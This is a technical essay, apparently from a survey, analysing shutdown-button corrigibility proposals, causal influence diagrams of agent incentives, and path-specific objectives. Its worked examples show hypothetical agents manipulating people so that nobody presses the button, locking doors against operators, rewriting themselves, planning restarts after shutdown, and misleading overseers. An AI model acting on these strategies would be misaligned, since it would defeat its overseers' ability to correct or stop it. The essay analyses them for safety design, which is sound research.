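Taylor's second objection to causal indifference concerns a future in which people push the button but it stays up, so they try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. That would reduce the agent's utility under u, so the agent benefits from making sure beforehand that they won't try.

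Suppose the agent gets 10 under u for ordinary work and people push the button half the time. If the button fails, they use force, and the agent gets 0. With the button held up, ordinary work then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent could instead put some effort into convincing people that nothing is wrong, so that nobody pushes, and get 9. If a clean shutdown scores 0 and q is one half, the two plans score 2.5 and 4.5, so the agent manipulates people. With these odds, the agent prefers manipulation whenever force would lower its utility by more than 2. In reality the button works and nobody would need force, so the manipulation mainly keeps people from ever pushing the button.

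Taylor considered telling people not to use force if the button fails, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic. The attacks in the simulations that Holtman cites also happen because a control doesn't work in the planning world.

### A coin that predicts the press

A commenter on Taylor and Olah's proposal described a different fault. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth 10 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 8 if it stays up, and anything else is worth nothing.

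| Policy | Real expected utility | Score in the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 9 | 4.5 |
| Always a paperclip | 5 | 5 |
| Always a staple | 4 | 4 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 0 | 4.5 |

In the edited model, the button is pressed half the time whatever the coin shows. An agent that has seen heads still assigns a probability of one half to a press, so it values a paperclip at 5 and a staple at 4. It always makes paperclips and earns 5 on average, although it could have earned 9. Causal indifference with q at one half gives the same scores. If paperclips and staples were worth the same, all four policies would tie, and the agent would have no reason to choose the right one.

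One reader replied that the designers had asked for this behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects that run through the button. The answer was that designers should also want the agent to react to signs of a coming press, without trying to influence the press. Such an agent would notice people preparing to shut it down, conclude that its goal was probably wrong, and start shutting down safely before it did more damage.

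The reader describes the objective correctly, but the objective was meant to remove the agent's influence over the button, and the agent has no influence over the coin. The intervention cuts every arrow into the button, including arrows that only carry information. An agent that runs heavy machinery would do worse as a result, because it would make no special preparations for a button press as worried people gathered around the button.

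Thorstad gives another reason to take such signs seriously. A shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing could end in catastrophe, so an agent that wants to avoid catastrophes should come to prefer shutting down. Causal indifference doesn't block this inference, because even with the button held up, people still push it for their usual reasons, and a push is still evidence of danger. But this helps only if the danger already lowers u, which the designers can't assume. Hudson similarly criticises the off-switch game, a model in which an agent accepts shutdown because it wants to serve a person and is unsure what that person wants. The result assumes an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and building one is an open problem.

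### What people would have chosen

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) tried to avoid the future in which the button fails and people panic. His agent bases its goal on what people would have chosen if it had done nothing. *Simplified explanation of stratification* illustrates the idea with a sheet of paper where people have written either u or v. In an hour, the agent will read the paper to learn which one to maximise. An ordinary agent would overwrite the paper with whichever is easier to maximise. Armstrong's agent maximises the one that would have been on the paper if it had done nothing, so it gains nothing by overwriting it.

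With doing nothing as the baseline, the score of an action a is

P(people choose u | baseline) × E_u[u | a] + P(people choose v | baseline) × E_v[v | a].

E_u averages over the circumstances in which people would have chosen u under the baseline, and E_v does the same for v. The agent computes E_u counterfactually. It first infers which background facts would lead people to choose u if it did nothing, then holds those facts fixed and predicts how its action would affect u.

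This agent handles the coin correctly because the coin is a background fact that it cannot affect. When it sees heads, it knows the button would have gone down anyway, so it makes a paperclip. It earns 9 on average.

Armstrong tested the method on an example in which a lottery ticket wins with probability 0.1 and people choose between two utilities, u and v, with probability 0.5 each. The agent can rig their choice so that they choose u if and only if the ticket wins. After a win, the agent can raise the chosen utility to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

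| Plan | Average u where people would have chosen u | Average v where people would have chosen v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Rig the choice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An agent that fixed the odds of each choice at one half and then conditioned on the choice would score the rigged plan at 0.75. Armstrong's agent scores it below doing nothing, because if people would have chosen v and the ticket wins, the rigging makes the agent's later self raise u instead, and v stays at 0.5.

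An earlier version, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, compares the rigged plan with an action that raises u to 1 in every future and sets v to 0.5, while the chance that people choose u happens to fall to 0.1. In both cases, an observer would see people choose u one time in ten, when it is worth 1, and otherwise choose v, when it is worth 0.5. But the second action scores 0.75, because it actually improves u for the people who would have chosen it.

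*The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* presents a case that seems to break the method. One random event determines whether people choose u or v, and another determines which of the two is worth 1 and which is worth 0. If the agent does nothing, people always choose the worthless one. The agent can reverse the second event so that they always choose the valuable one, which raises its score from 0 to 1. The post describes this action as sensible but hard to reconcile with indifference. It looks harmless, because it changes what the agent can achieve without changing people's choice. If the agent instead got people to choose the valuable one by changing their choice, it would still score 0.

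The more serious weakness is the baseline. Taylor pointed out that people would hardly ever shut down an agent that did nothing, so the agent would give v almost no weight. In Taylor's example, only impatient people would switch off an idle agent. The agent tries to learn whether it is dealing with patient or impatient people, and shuts down only for the impatient ones. It ignores patient people who press the button because of something it has done. Armstrong agreed with this description. *Simplified explanation of stratification* also concedes that a change of mind counts only if it would have happened anyway. It doubts that a causal graph alone can show whether people have learned from the agent's behaviour or been manipulated by the agent.

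*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* recommends a similar method, the policy counterfactual, only where people don't need actual control over the agent. In its example, a robot at a concert can decide whether to serve a visitor based on whether he would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards. This depends only on the visitor's age, so the robot gains nothing by giving everybody a wristband. But if the staff took back an adult's wristband because he was drunk, the robot would keep serving him.

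### Intervening on people's wishes

Another proposal, from the forum LessWrong, intervenes on whether people want to press the button. The agent's utility is the sum of two terms. The first rewards the agent for shutting down after a press, evaluated in a future where something outside its control makes people want to press the button. The second is u, evaluated in a future where nobody ever wants to press it.

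Everything between people's wish to press the button and the shutdown works as it does in reality. This removes the agent's reason to prevent resistance, because the button works in the future where people want to press it, and nobody wants to stop the agent in the other future. It also gives the agent a reason to maintain the robotic arm that presses the button, which an agent under causal indifference would value only for its metal. The agent has no reason to frighten people into pressing, since its actions do not affect their wishes in either future. It would watch them closely for signs of what they want, and the proposer admitted that this could become invasive.

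A critic worried that the agent would dismiss people's real wishes. Suppose u favours a plan that would kill everyone. People see the agent preparing it and want to press the button. The agent locks the doors and tells them that their wish has ordinary causes and that only a wish imposed from outside counts.

The proposer replied that the agent has no special way to detect interventions. Designers would train it in simulations that include whatever alarm its plans cause, and then make the simulated people want to press the button. If the people already want to press it, the intervention changes nothing. An agent that had locked the doors would therefore do badly in training, even when people had good reasons to press the button.

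The critic then suggested that the agent could frighten people to find out which future it was in: the first if they reached for the button, the second if they stayed calm. The proposer answered that people's wishes could change during the simulation, so early calm wouldn't show which future it was. But if people settled on a final wish at some unknown later date, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown early on, since they might still change their minds. To fix this, the proposer treated every future in which people want to press the button at any time as a shutdown future.

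The critic eventually reduced the idea to an agent that is certain its behaviour does not affect how people's desire to shut it down develops. Its utility function rewards shutdown if that desire ever passes some threshold, and is u otherwise. The critic saw no quick way to break this version and called it progress, but doubted that training would produce such an agent, because a capable agent would notice that people in the real world react to what it does, which never happened in training. The proposer thought a neural network would learn an exception for shutdown wishes, since every training episode would confirm it.

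The proposer's reply works as long as the agent takes any wish it sees as proof that it is in the shutdown future. An agent that understands where the wish came from can conclude that it is in neither future, and its utility function then does not specify what it should do. The design depends on a false belief that is harder to maintain the better the agent understands people. The proposer also conceded a simpler loophole, in which the agent arranges to restart later and pursue u, then shuts down to satisfy the first term.

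### Wanting to stop updating

Designers who want the agent to respond to warning signs could let it update its probability of a button press as evidence comes in. In the discussion under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Taylor objected that such an agent may have an incentive to modify itself to stop updating.

The coin example shows why. Before the toss, the agent assigns a probability of one half to the button being pressed, and its edited model has no link between the coin and the button. It predicts that after the toss it will treat heads as evidence of a press, and so will make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. Under its current probabilities, that policy has an expected utility of 4.5. If it rewrites itself to keep the probability of a press at one half whatever it sees, it will always make paperclips, which has an expected utility of 5. The agent would therefore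 give up as much as 0.5 in utility for this rewrite, even though the rewrite lowers its real expected utility from 9 to 5.

A fixed q avoids the problem. In the version with the hidden die, the agent maximises one unchanging utility function, so it has no reason to overrule its later self. Designers who also want it to react to the coin would have to keep the coin's arrow to the button and cut only the arrows that carry the agent's influence. This is easy for a coin but much harder for people's mood, which both predicts a press and responds to what the agent does.

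Armstrong's agent keeps the coin's arrow but, as Armstrong acknowledges, is unstable for another reason. It cares about what people would have chosen under the baseline, while its later self will follow what they actually choose. Whenever the two might differ, it gains by rewriting its later self to follow the hypothetical choice. Armstrong notes that the agent has no particular reason to keep the mechanism through which people choose, and suggests that compensatory rewards could make the agent stable.

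A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal suggested that, for a button people can press at any time, the agent should assume an exponential waiting time, for example with an even chance of a press within ten years. This distribution is memoryless, so after ten years without a press, the agent would still see an even chance of one in the next ten. The commenter noted that an agent that thinks a person might press the button in 1,000 years could infer that the person will live that long and needs no protection. To avoid this, the commenter suggested using the assumption only to calculate utilities, and an accurate model for everything else.

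### Seeing what the model rules out

A similar difficulty arises when the agent sees the real button in a state that its edited model excludes. Another commenter asked how Wentworth and Lorell's subagents could keep planning in worlds they believed to be contradictory. Someone replied by comparing the subagents to causal decision theorists, but had not worked out how the comparison applies to the button.

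The contradiction does little harm when there is only one chance to press the button, because the subagent that turns out to be wrong has already given up control by the time the button's state is fixed. With many steps it could matter more. If people press the button at step 5, the subagent for a first press at step 9 still models the button as unpressed. If that subagent treats its observations as evidence, it can only conclude that the sensor is faulty. Holtman's design avoids this by starting each new planning world from the present state, so that the planning world contradicts only what will happen later.

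The proposal to intervene on wishes faces a milder form of the problem. A commenter pointed out that if u offers far more than a successful shutdown does, the agent will have an incentive to avoid being stopped by a faked camera image, and so to disable anything that could shut it down before it is sure the request is real. The proposer accepted that designers would have to weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed request.

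### The independence axiom

An agent built from subagents can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that mixing a third lottery C into lotteries A and B, with the same probability, never changes which of the two an agent prefers. A coin toss between A and B therefore cannot be better than both. If A is at least as good as B, then replacing B with A in the toss cannot make it worse, and the result is A. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* argues for rejecting the axiom and defends agents that sometimes prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes.

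Vetoes can produce such preferences. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the work subagent and −1 to the shutdown subagent, plan B is worth the reverse, and the default is worth 0 to both. The shutdown subagent vetoes A and the work subagent vetoes B. A coin toss between the plans is worth 4.5 to each, so both accept it. The agent thus prefers the toss to the default, and the default to either plan. Causal indifference doesn't produce such preferences, because it averages the two utilities with fixed weights.

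A commenter thought that Wentworth and Lorell's agent must violate the axiom, since it should prefer a lottery over the button's state to either state for certain. The reply was that this isn't obvious, because the subagents negotiate over many things and may still act like a single expected utility maximiser.

Whether a violation matters depends on whether the agent can commit to a plan. The textbook chapter *Risk* presents the influential argument that people who violate the axioms of expected utility make patently bad choices in problems with several stages. In the example above, an outsider could charge each subagent 1 for the coin toss. Both would pay, because the toss would still be worth 3.5 to each. If the coin then selected plan A, the shutdown subagent would veto it, and the agent would end up with the default, having paid for nothing. The binding contracts that Wentworth and Lorell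 assume would prevent this. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that giving up the axiom does not make an agent exploitable and that the most stable agents may violate it. This is plausible if the agent sticks to its plan, but not if it renegotiates after every coin toss.

### Copies and forecasts of the button

Intervening on one button leaves any copy of that button connected to its causes. A commenter expected the two-subagent proposal to fail in the same kinds of cases as causal decision theory, such as Newcomb's problem, which involves a reliable predictor.

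Suppose a supplier runs an accurate simulation of the people and their button, and withholds materials whenever the simulated button goes down, which reduces the agent's payoff by 4. The simulated people push the button half the time, as the real ones do. If the agent's model holds the real button up, ordinary work has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. If the agent spends some effort calming people, so that nobody pushes the button in reality or in the simulation, it gets 9. It therefore manipulates people again, even though its model fixes the real button's state.

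The commenter suggested also intervening on every simulated instance of the button. This borrows from functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as determining the output of every copy of the same computation. Ordinary work is then worth 10 again, and the agent leaves people alone.

Designers would still have to say what counts as a copy. A supplier might ask people whether they are getting nervous, and hold back materials if they say yes. That forecast contains no simulated button, but it gives the agent the same reason to calm people. Intervening on people's wishes would remove that reason if their answers depend only on those wishes, but would not remove it when a supplier runs a simulation, because the simulated people have wishes of their own.

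## Reading incentives off a causal influence diagram

Holding the shutdown button fixed does not stop an agent from calming people if a supplier's forecast depends on their mood. To find such cases in advance, designers have to trace every route by which an action can change utility. A causal influence diagram shows these routes. Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use them in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to predict what a system trained on a given objective will have reason to do.

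### A diagram of a recommender

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what it maximises, and ordinary nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision is an information link, so the agent knows that variable when it chooses. The structural version adds noise and a function for every node except the decision. The agent's policy supplies the decision's function, which turns the diagram into a structural causal model.

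Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's preferences, but not to change them to get more clicks. Arrows run from the user's original preferences to the system's profile of the user and to the user's later preferences, which are the protected variable. An information link runs from the profile to the decision about which posts to show. The posts affect the later preferences, and both affect the clicks.

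The graphical tests use only these arrows, but some invented numbers make the definitions easier to follow. Suppose half of users start as sports fans and half as politics fans, and the profile is always accurate. Political posts make politics fans angry, and nothing else changes anyone's preferences.

| Later preferences | Clicks on sports posts | Clicks on political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sports fan | 6 | 2 |
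| Calm politics fan | 5 | 4 |
| Angry politics fan | 5 | 10 |

The best policy shows sports posts to sports fans and political posts to politics fans. It gets 6 clicks from sports fans and 10 from politics fans, an average of 8.

Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for each of four concepts. Two of the tests require first removing any information links that cannot help the agent.

| Concept | Graphical test | Nodes that pass |
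|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Knowing the variable could tell the agent something new about utility | Original preferences, profile |
| Response incentive | Directed path from the variable to the decision, without useless links | Original preferences, profile |
| Value of control | Directed path from the variable to utility, without useless links | All except the decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | Directed path from the decision to utility through the variable | Later preferences, clicks |

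### What the agent would use

A variable has value of information if the agent could get more expected utility by knowing it before choosing. Without the profile, the recommender would do best to show everybody political posts, for an average of 6 clicks. Knowing the profile raises that average by 2 clicks, so the profile has value of information.

The test for value of information uses d-separation, a rule for determining whether information can flow between two variables. Information can travel along a path with or against the arrows. A variable in the middle of the path blocks it if the agent knows that variable. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, which blocks the path unless the agent knows it or one of its effects. To test a variable, one adds an information link from it to the decision, treats the decision and the agent's other observations as known,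 and looks for an open path from the variable to utility.

The profile passes the test because a path leads from it back to the original preferences, then forward through the later preferences to the clicks. If the recommender also saw an account number that affected nothing else, that number would fail, because the known posts and profile would block every path from it to the clicks. The test does not apply to the later preferences, because they are effects of the recommender's choice and it cannot observe them before choosing.

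A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing it from outside would change the decision in some cases. The original preferences have one even though the recommender never sees them directly, because turning a sports fan into a politics fan would change the profile and therefore the posts the recommender chooses.

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or a response incentive without value of information. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. An optimal predictor may therefore have to respond to race through the school, even though adding race as an input would not improve the prediction. Hiding the school removes the response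 incentive, but adding race could then improve the prediction.

Designers want an agent to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, because without one some optimal policy ignores the button. But a response incentive does not make the agent obedient, since an agent that ran away whenever someone pressed the button would also have one.

### What the agent would influence

A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing the function that determines it. The recommender would average 10 clicks instead of 8 if it could make every user angry, or if it could make every user a politics fan before they saw its posts. Users' original interests therefore have value of control, even though the recommender cannot change them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by this standard, a chess program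 always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so.

The instrumental control incentive includes only influence that the agent can exert through its decision. There is such an incentive on X, given what the agent has observed, if under every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision d. The term X_d is the value X would have taken had the agent chosen d, with the same noise. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while everything else still responded to the agent's actual decision. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value given to X is itself the answer to a counterfactual question.

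For a politics fan in the example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The optimal policy shows political posts. The user becomes angry and clicks 10 times.
2. Let d be showing sports posts. The same user would then have stayed calm.
3. Keep the political posts, but set the user's later preferences to calm. The user clicks 4 times.

Since 4 differs from 10, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on this user's preferences. For a sports fan, both sides of the formula equal 6, so the recommender has no such incentive.

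In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the formula using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

The definition does not require the agent's actual influence to raise its utility. Suppose sports posts made sports fans bored, so that they clicked 6 times instead of 8. The two sides of the formula would be 8 and 6, so the recommender would have an instrumental control incentive on boredom, even though it loses clicks by causing it. If the recommender had a separate copy of the decision that affected only boredom, it would use that copy to keep users interested. An instrumental control incentive is therefore broader than a manipulation incentive, which requires a gain.

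In the supplier example, people's mood lies on a path from the agent's action through the forecast to utility, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on their mood even with the button held fixed.

### Why the path matters

Such a path is necessary. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. If the decision cannot affect X, X_d equals X for every value of the noise, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. If X cannot affect utility, utility is the same whatever value X takes. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal in every model with that graph.

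When there is a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. In one such model, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under a choice of 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including utility.

Other models with the same graph may have no incentive. If angry politics fans clicked on political posts only 4 times, as calm fans do, the recommender would show everybody sports posts and gain nothing by changing their preferences. The test can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests that a proof might follow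 the one for d-separation, which shows that variables joined by an open path are dependent in almost all models.

### Means and side effects

An agent can also change a protected variable without gaining anything from the change. Suppose calm politics fans click on political posts 10 times instead of 4. The recommender still shows them these posts, which still make them angry, but it would get the same 10 clicks if they stayed calm. It therefore no longer has an instrumental control incentive, even though the users are no better off.

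Carey's thesis, which contains a revised and extended version of the two earlier papers, introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. Designers choose a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, the variable's average distance from its baseline value exceeds the threshold. For example, suppose the baseline policy shows everybody sports posts, and the distance is 1 for a user whose preferences differ from their baseline value and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy makes half of users angry, so the average distance is 0.5, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.5.

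The graphical test requires both the variable and some utility node to be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not affect utility. If the decision cannot affect the variable, all policies leave it at its baseline value. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive therefore also passes this test.

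This distinction explains why causal indifference does not prevent a chatbot from flattering its users. Causal indifference removes the instrumental control incentive on the request to stop, but it can leave an impact incentive on the real request.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without choosing its policy for the sake of influencing that variable. Carey addresses this with a definition of intent. In one of its two forms, the agent intends to influence X if, without that influence, its chosen policy would do no better than an alternative. With the original numbers, politics fans who stayed calm would each click on political posts 4 times, fewer than the 5 clicks from sports posts, so the recommender chooses political posts because they cause anger. If calm politics fans clicked on political posts 6 times, the control incentive would remain, since 6 differs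 from 10, but the recommender would choose those posts even if they caused no anger. The graph cannot distinguish these two cases, because the tests for intent and for a control incentive check for the same path.

One remedy for side effects is to subtract a penalty from the agent's utility when the agent moves a protected variable, such as people's preferences, away from its baseline. The penalty adds a path from later preferences to utility, so it can create an instrumental control incentive where there was none. This gives the agent a reason to hold people's preferences in place. Carey considers this appropriate if, for example, a recommender should suppress content that other people made to draw users into political extremism. It would be less desirable if users were changing their minds for good reasons.

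### Several decisions

The four tests in *Agent Incentives* assume a single decision. Designers can apply them to an agent that acts many times by treating its choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. They can also study one action while holding the policies for the others fixed. This can mislead because those policies might change if the agent gained or lost some influence.

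Carey illustrates the problem with a lock that opens when two dials both show 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second, but an agent that has set it to 8 has none, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next. He therefore defines four versions of each incentive, based on whether it must exist under all policies for the other decisions or only some, and whether those policies must be optimal. The tests for a single decision can still rule out an incentive but not confirm one. If a variable fails the test when the other decisions are treated as ordinary nodes, none of the four versions can be present.

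For diagrams with several decisions, complete tests exist only for value of information, and only for some graphs. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives one for diagrams in which the agent never forgets anything that would still help it choose. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) shows that information can also matter in many graphs without this property, but finding a complete test for them is still an open problem.

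*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the path test to compare two ways of training a reinforcement learning agent over many steps. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of its present and future rewards, so it has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent maximises only the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. It has no control incentive on any later state or reward, so it has no reason to prepare a trick now that would increase its reward several steps later. However, it can still increase its current reward by misleading the overseer about the current step.

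### Whether the graph is right

These conclusions depend on the arrows being correct, and data on the outcomes of an agent's policies may not be enough to check them. In an example of Carey's, a decision D is 0 or 1, W copies D, and utility is W + D. Another diagram could omit the arrow from W to utility and define utility as 2 × D. Both models give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. To tell them apart, one has to know how utility would respond if an outside intervention changed W while D stayed the same.

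Designers often know part of the graph because they built the agent and its objective. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) provides an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph, based on how much value each variable contributes together with its direct effects. The algorithm still needs a correct causal graph. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw its own diagram before acting and revise it as it learns more. People can inspect this diagram, but it is only as accurate as the language model's understanding of the situation.

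Designers also have to decide which part of a system counts as the agent. Carey considers a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the whole program is the agent and real reward is its utility, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so the agent can have a control incentive on it. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction, its utility is the prediction, and the next state is a side effect. The program behaves identically in both cases, and the test for an impact incentive gives the same result for both diagrams. The impact test is therefore the safer check when designers are unsure which part to treat as the agent.

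Even with a correct graph, one variable can act as a proxy for another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that a control incentive on one variable may lead to the same decisions as a control incentive on another. For example, a recommender that gains by keeping people awake might choose the same posts as one that gains by making them angry.

### Whether the agent follows its incentives

The definitions describe optimal policies, but a trained system may be too weak to find one or may have learned a different goal. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them. A model that developers have given a character of its own might pursue such tricks for other reasons.

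*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove a related result about honesty. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers cannot observe sunshine, so their diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. They can reward correct answers about what they do observe. An honest system would earn full reward, but so would one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge true, and the two can differ when the developers would judge wrongly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if every judgement during training is correct. Removing a control incentive from the training objective has the same limitation, because good behaviour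 in training does not determine which goal the system has learned.

The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains 6 clicks by angering a user has the same diagram as one that gains a hundredth of a click. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests how incentives affect the behaviour of agents built on language models. The agent is permitted to take a certain action in two versions of a task, but the action helps with the task in only one. The difference in how often the agent takes the action shows how much the action's usefulness affects its behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes describing the incentives in a causal graph from measuring whether an incentive installed in a running agent changes what it does.

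Calculating the strength of a control incentive from its definition is harder. In the recommender example, it requires knowing what a user would click if they had seen political posts but had the preferences that sports posts would have left them with. No experiment can reveal this counterfactual, so the designers need further assumptions about how preferences change.

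## Path-specific objectives

A causal influence diagram shows which path gives an agent a reason to influence a protected variable. Designers often cannot remove that path from the world. For example, a recommender has to show people posts, and posts affect what people like. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the path from the agent's objective. Their agent scores each action as if the protected variable took the value it would have had under a default action, and counts everything else that the action changes.

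The method is designed for variables that are easy to abuse and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage, and a recommender that used its recommendations to change beliefs could do a lot of harm.

### Effects along chosen paths

The method builds on Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which defines the effect of one variable on another along only some of the arrows in a causal graph. To find the effect on Y of setting X to x instead of a reference value x̄, one chooses which arrows to keep and which to cut, then considers a single case with fixed noise.

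1. Run the model with X = x̄ and record the value of every variable.
2. Run it again with the same noise and X = x. Along the arrows that were kept, each variable responds to the new values of its causes. Along the cut arrows, it responds to the values recorded in step 1.
3. Subtract the first value of Y from the second.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give an example with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly could ask how AZT would affect survival if each patient received the antibiotics he or she would have received without AZT. In the causal graph, the researcher cuts the arrow from antibiotics to survival and keeps all the others. This differs from giving every patient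 the same dose of antibiotics, because the treatment patients would have received without AZT can vary.

### The objective

Let Z be the protected variable, a the action under consideration and ā the default action. Cutting every path from the action to Z leaves the effect

U_{a, Z_ā} − U_ā.

The first term is the utility of doing a when Z takes the value it would have had under ā, with the same noise. The second term, the utility of the default action, is the same for every a, so the agent can drop it and maximise the average of U_{a, Z_ā}. This objective uses the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines the test for an instrumental control incentive.

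In the earlier recommender example, political posts make politics fans angry, and angry fans click on them 10 times. Calm politics fans click 4 times on political posts and 5 times on sports posts. Suppose the default is to show sports posts, which don't change anyone's preferences. The recommender now scores political posts for a politics fan using the calm preferences that sports posts would have left, and gets 4. Sports posts score 5, so it shows those instead. Sports fans still get sports posts and click 6 times. The average falls from 8 clicks to 5.5 because 6 of each politics fan's 10 clicks depended on the anger.

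The path test for causal influence diagrams shows why this removes the instrumental control incentive. Maximising the path-specific objective in the real model is equivalent to maximising ordinary utility in the model with those arrows removed. In that model, no directed path runs from the decision to Z, so none runs through Z to utility. In the real world, the decision can still affect Z, and the agent may change it unintentionally.

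When the agent acts many times, the cut must also cover indirect routes from its actions to Z. A post might keep a user awake, and lack of sleep might later make the user angry. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into Z from the agent's present and future actions and from the rest of the state. They leave the arrows that start at Z in place, so the agent still responds to what people are like. To evaluate its present action, the agent must also assume a policy for its later actions, and it uses the one it currently expects to follow.

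Causal indifference also removes the link from the agent's action to the protected variable, but it gives each value a fixed weight, while a path-specific objective keeps information from background facts. In the earlier example where a coin toss predicts whether the shutdown button will go down, a path-specific agent that sees heads prepares for the button to go down, because heads means it would also have gone down under the default. Armstrong's stratified agent does the same, but it always uses what people would have chosen if it had done nothing from the start. The agent of Farquhar and colleagues instead begins a new comparison from the real state at each step.

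### From a baseline to an action

In practice, the method has five steps.

1. Divide the state of the world into the protected variable Z and everything else.
2. Choose a baseline that determines how Z would develop without the agent's influence.
3. Starting from the present state, simulate Z under that baseline and record its values.
4. Simulate each candidate action, using the recorded values wherever something depends on Z, and let everything else respond normally.
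5. Take the action with the highest total reward, observe the new state, and repeat.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Values given to Z | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What Z would become if the agent followed a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | What a chosen rule predicts from the present state | Designers know how Z tends to change by itself |
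| Fixed value | The present value of Z | Z changes little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations. Whichever baseline designers choose, the recorded values must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. The values should also not depend on the policy the agent is still learning, because the usual proofs that training settles on a good policy would not apply otherwise.

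The baseline can change the agent's behaviour completely, so a path-specific objective is only as good as the default that designers choose. If the default in the recommender example is to show political posts, politics fans would have been angry anyway. Political posts then score 10 and sports posts 5, so the recommender shows political posts and makes the fans angry. It still has no instrumental control incentive, because it treats their anger as inevitable. If designers took the baseline from the agent's own behaviour, as Taylor and Olah's objective does, showing sports posts and showing political posts would both be solutions, because sports posts leave these fans calm and are best for calm fans, while political posts make them angry and are best for angry fans.

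### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way, the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. The protected variable is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, then the task ends | Reward of 1, then the task ends |
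| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, then the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river, no reward | – |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed value as its baseline, which means it assumes the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It expects the short way to remain blocked, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1.

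If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent's next simulation starts with the person there. The agent then takes the short way and earns 10. It therefore adapts to changes in the protected variable that it did not plan.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers could also have subtracted 11 from the reward for pushing. The ordinary plan would then be worth 10 − 11 = −1, and the long way would still be worth 1. Farquhar and colleagues use this corrected reward only to judge the agents, because they intend their method for variables where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

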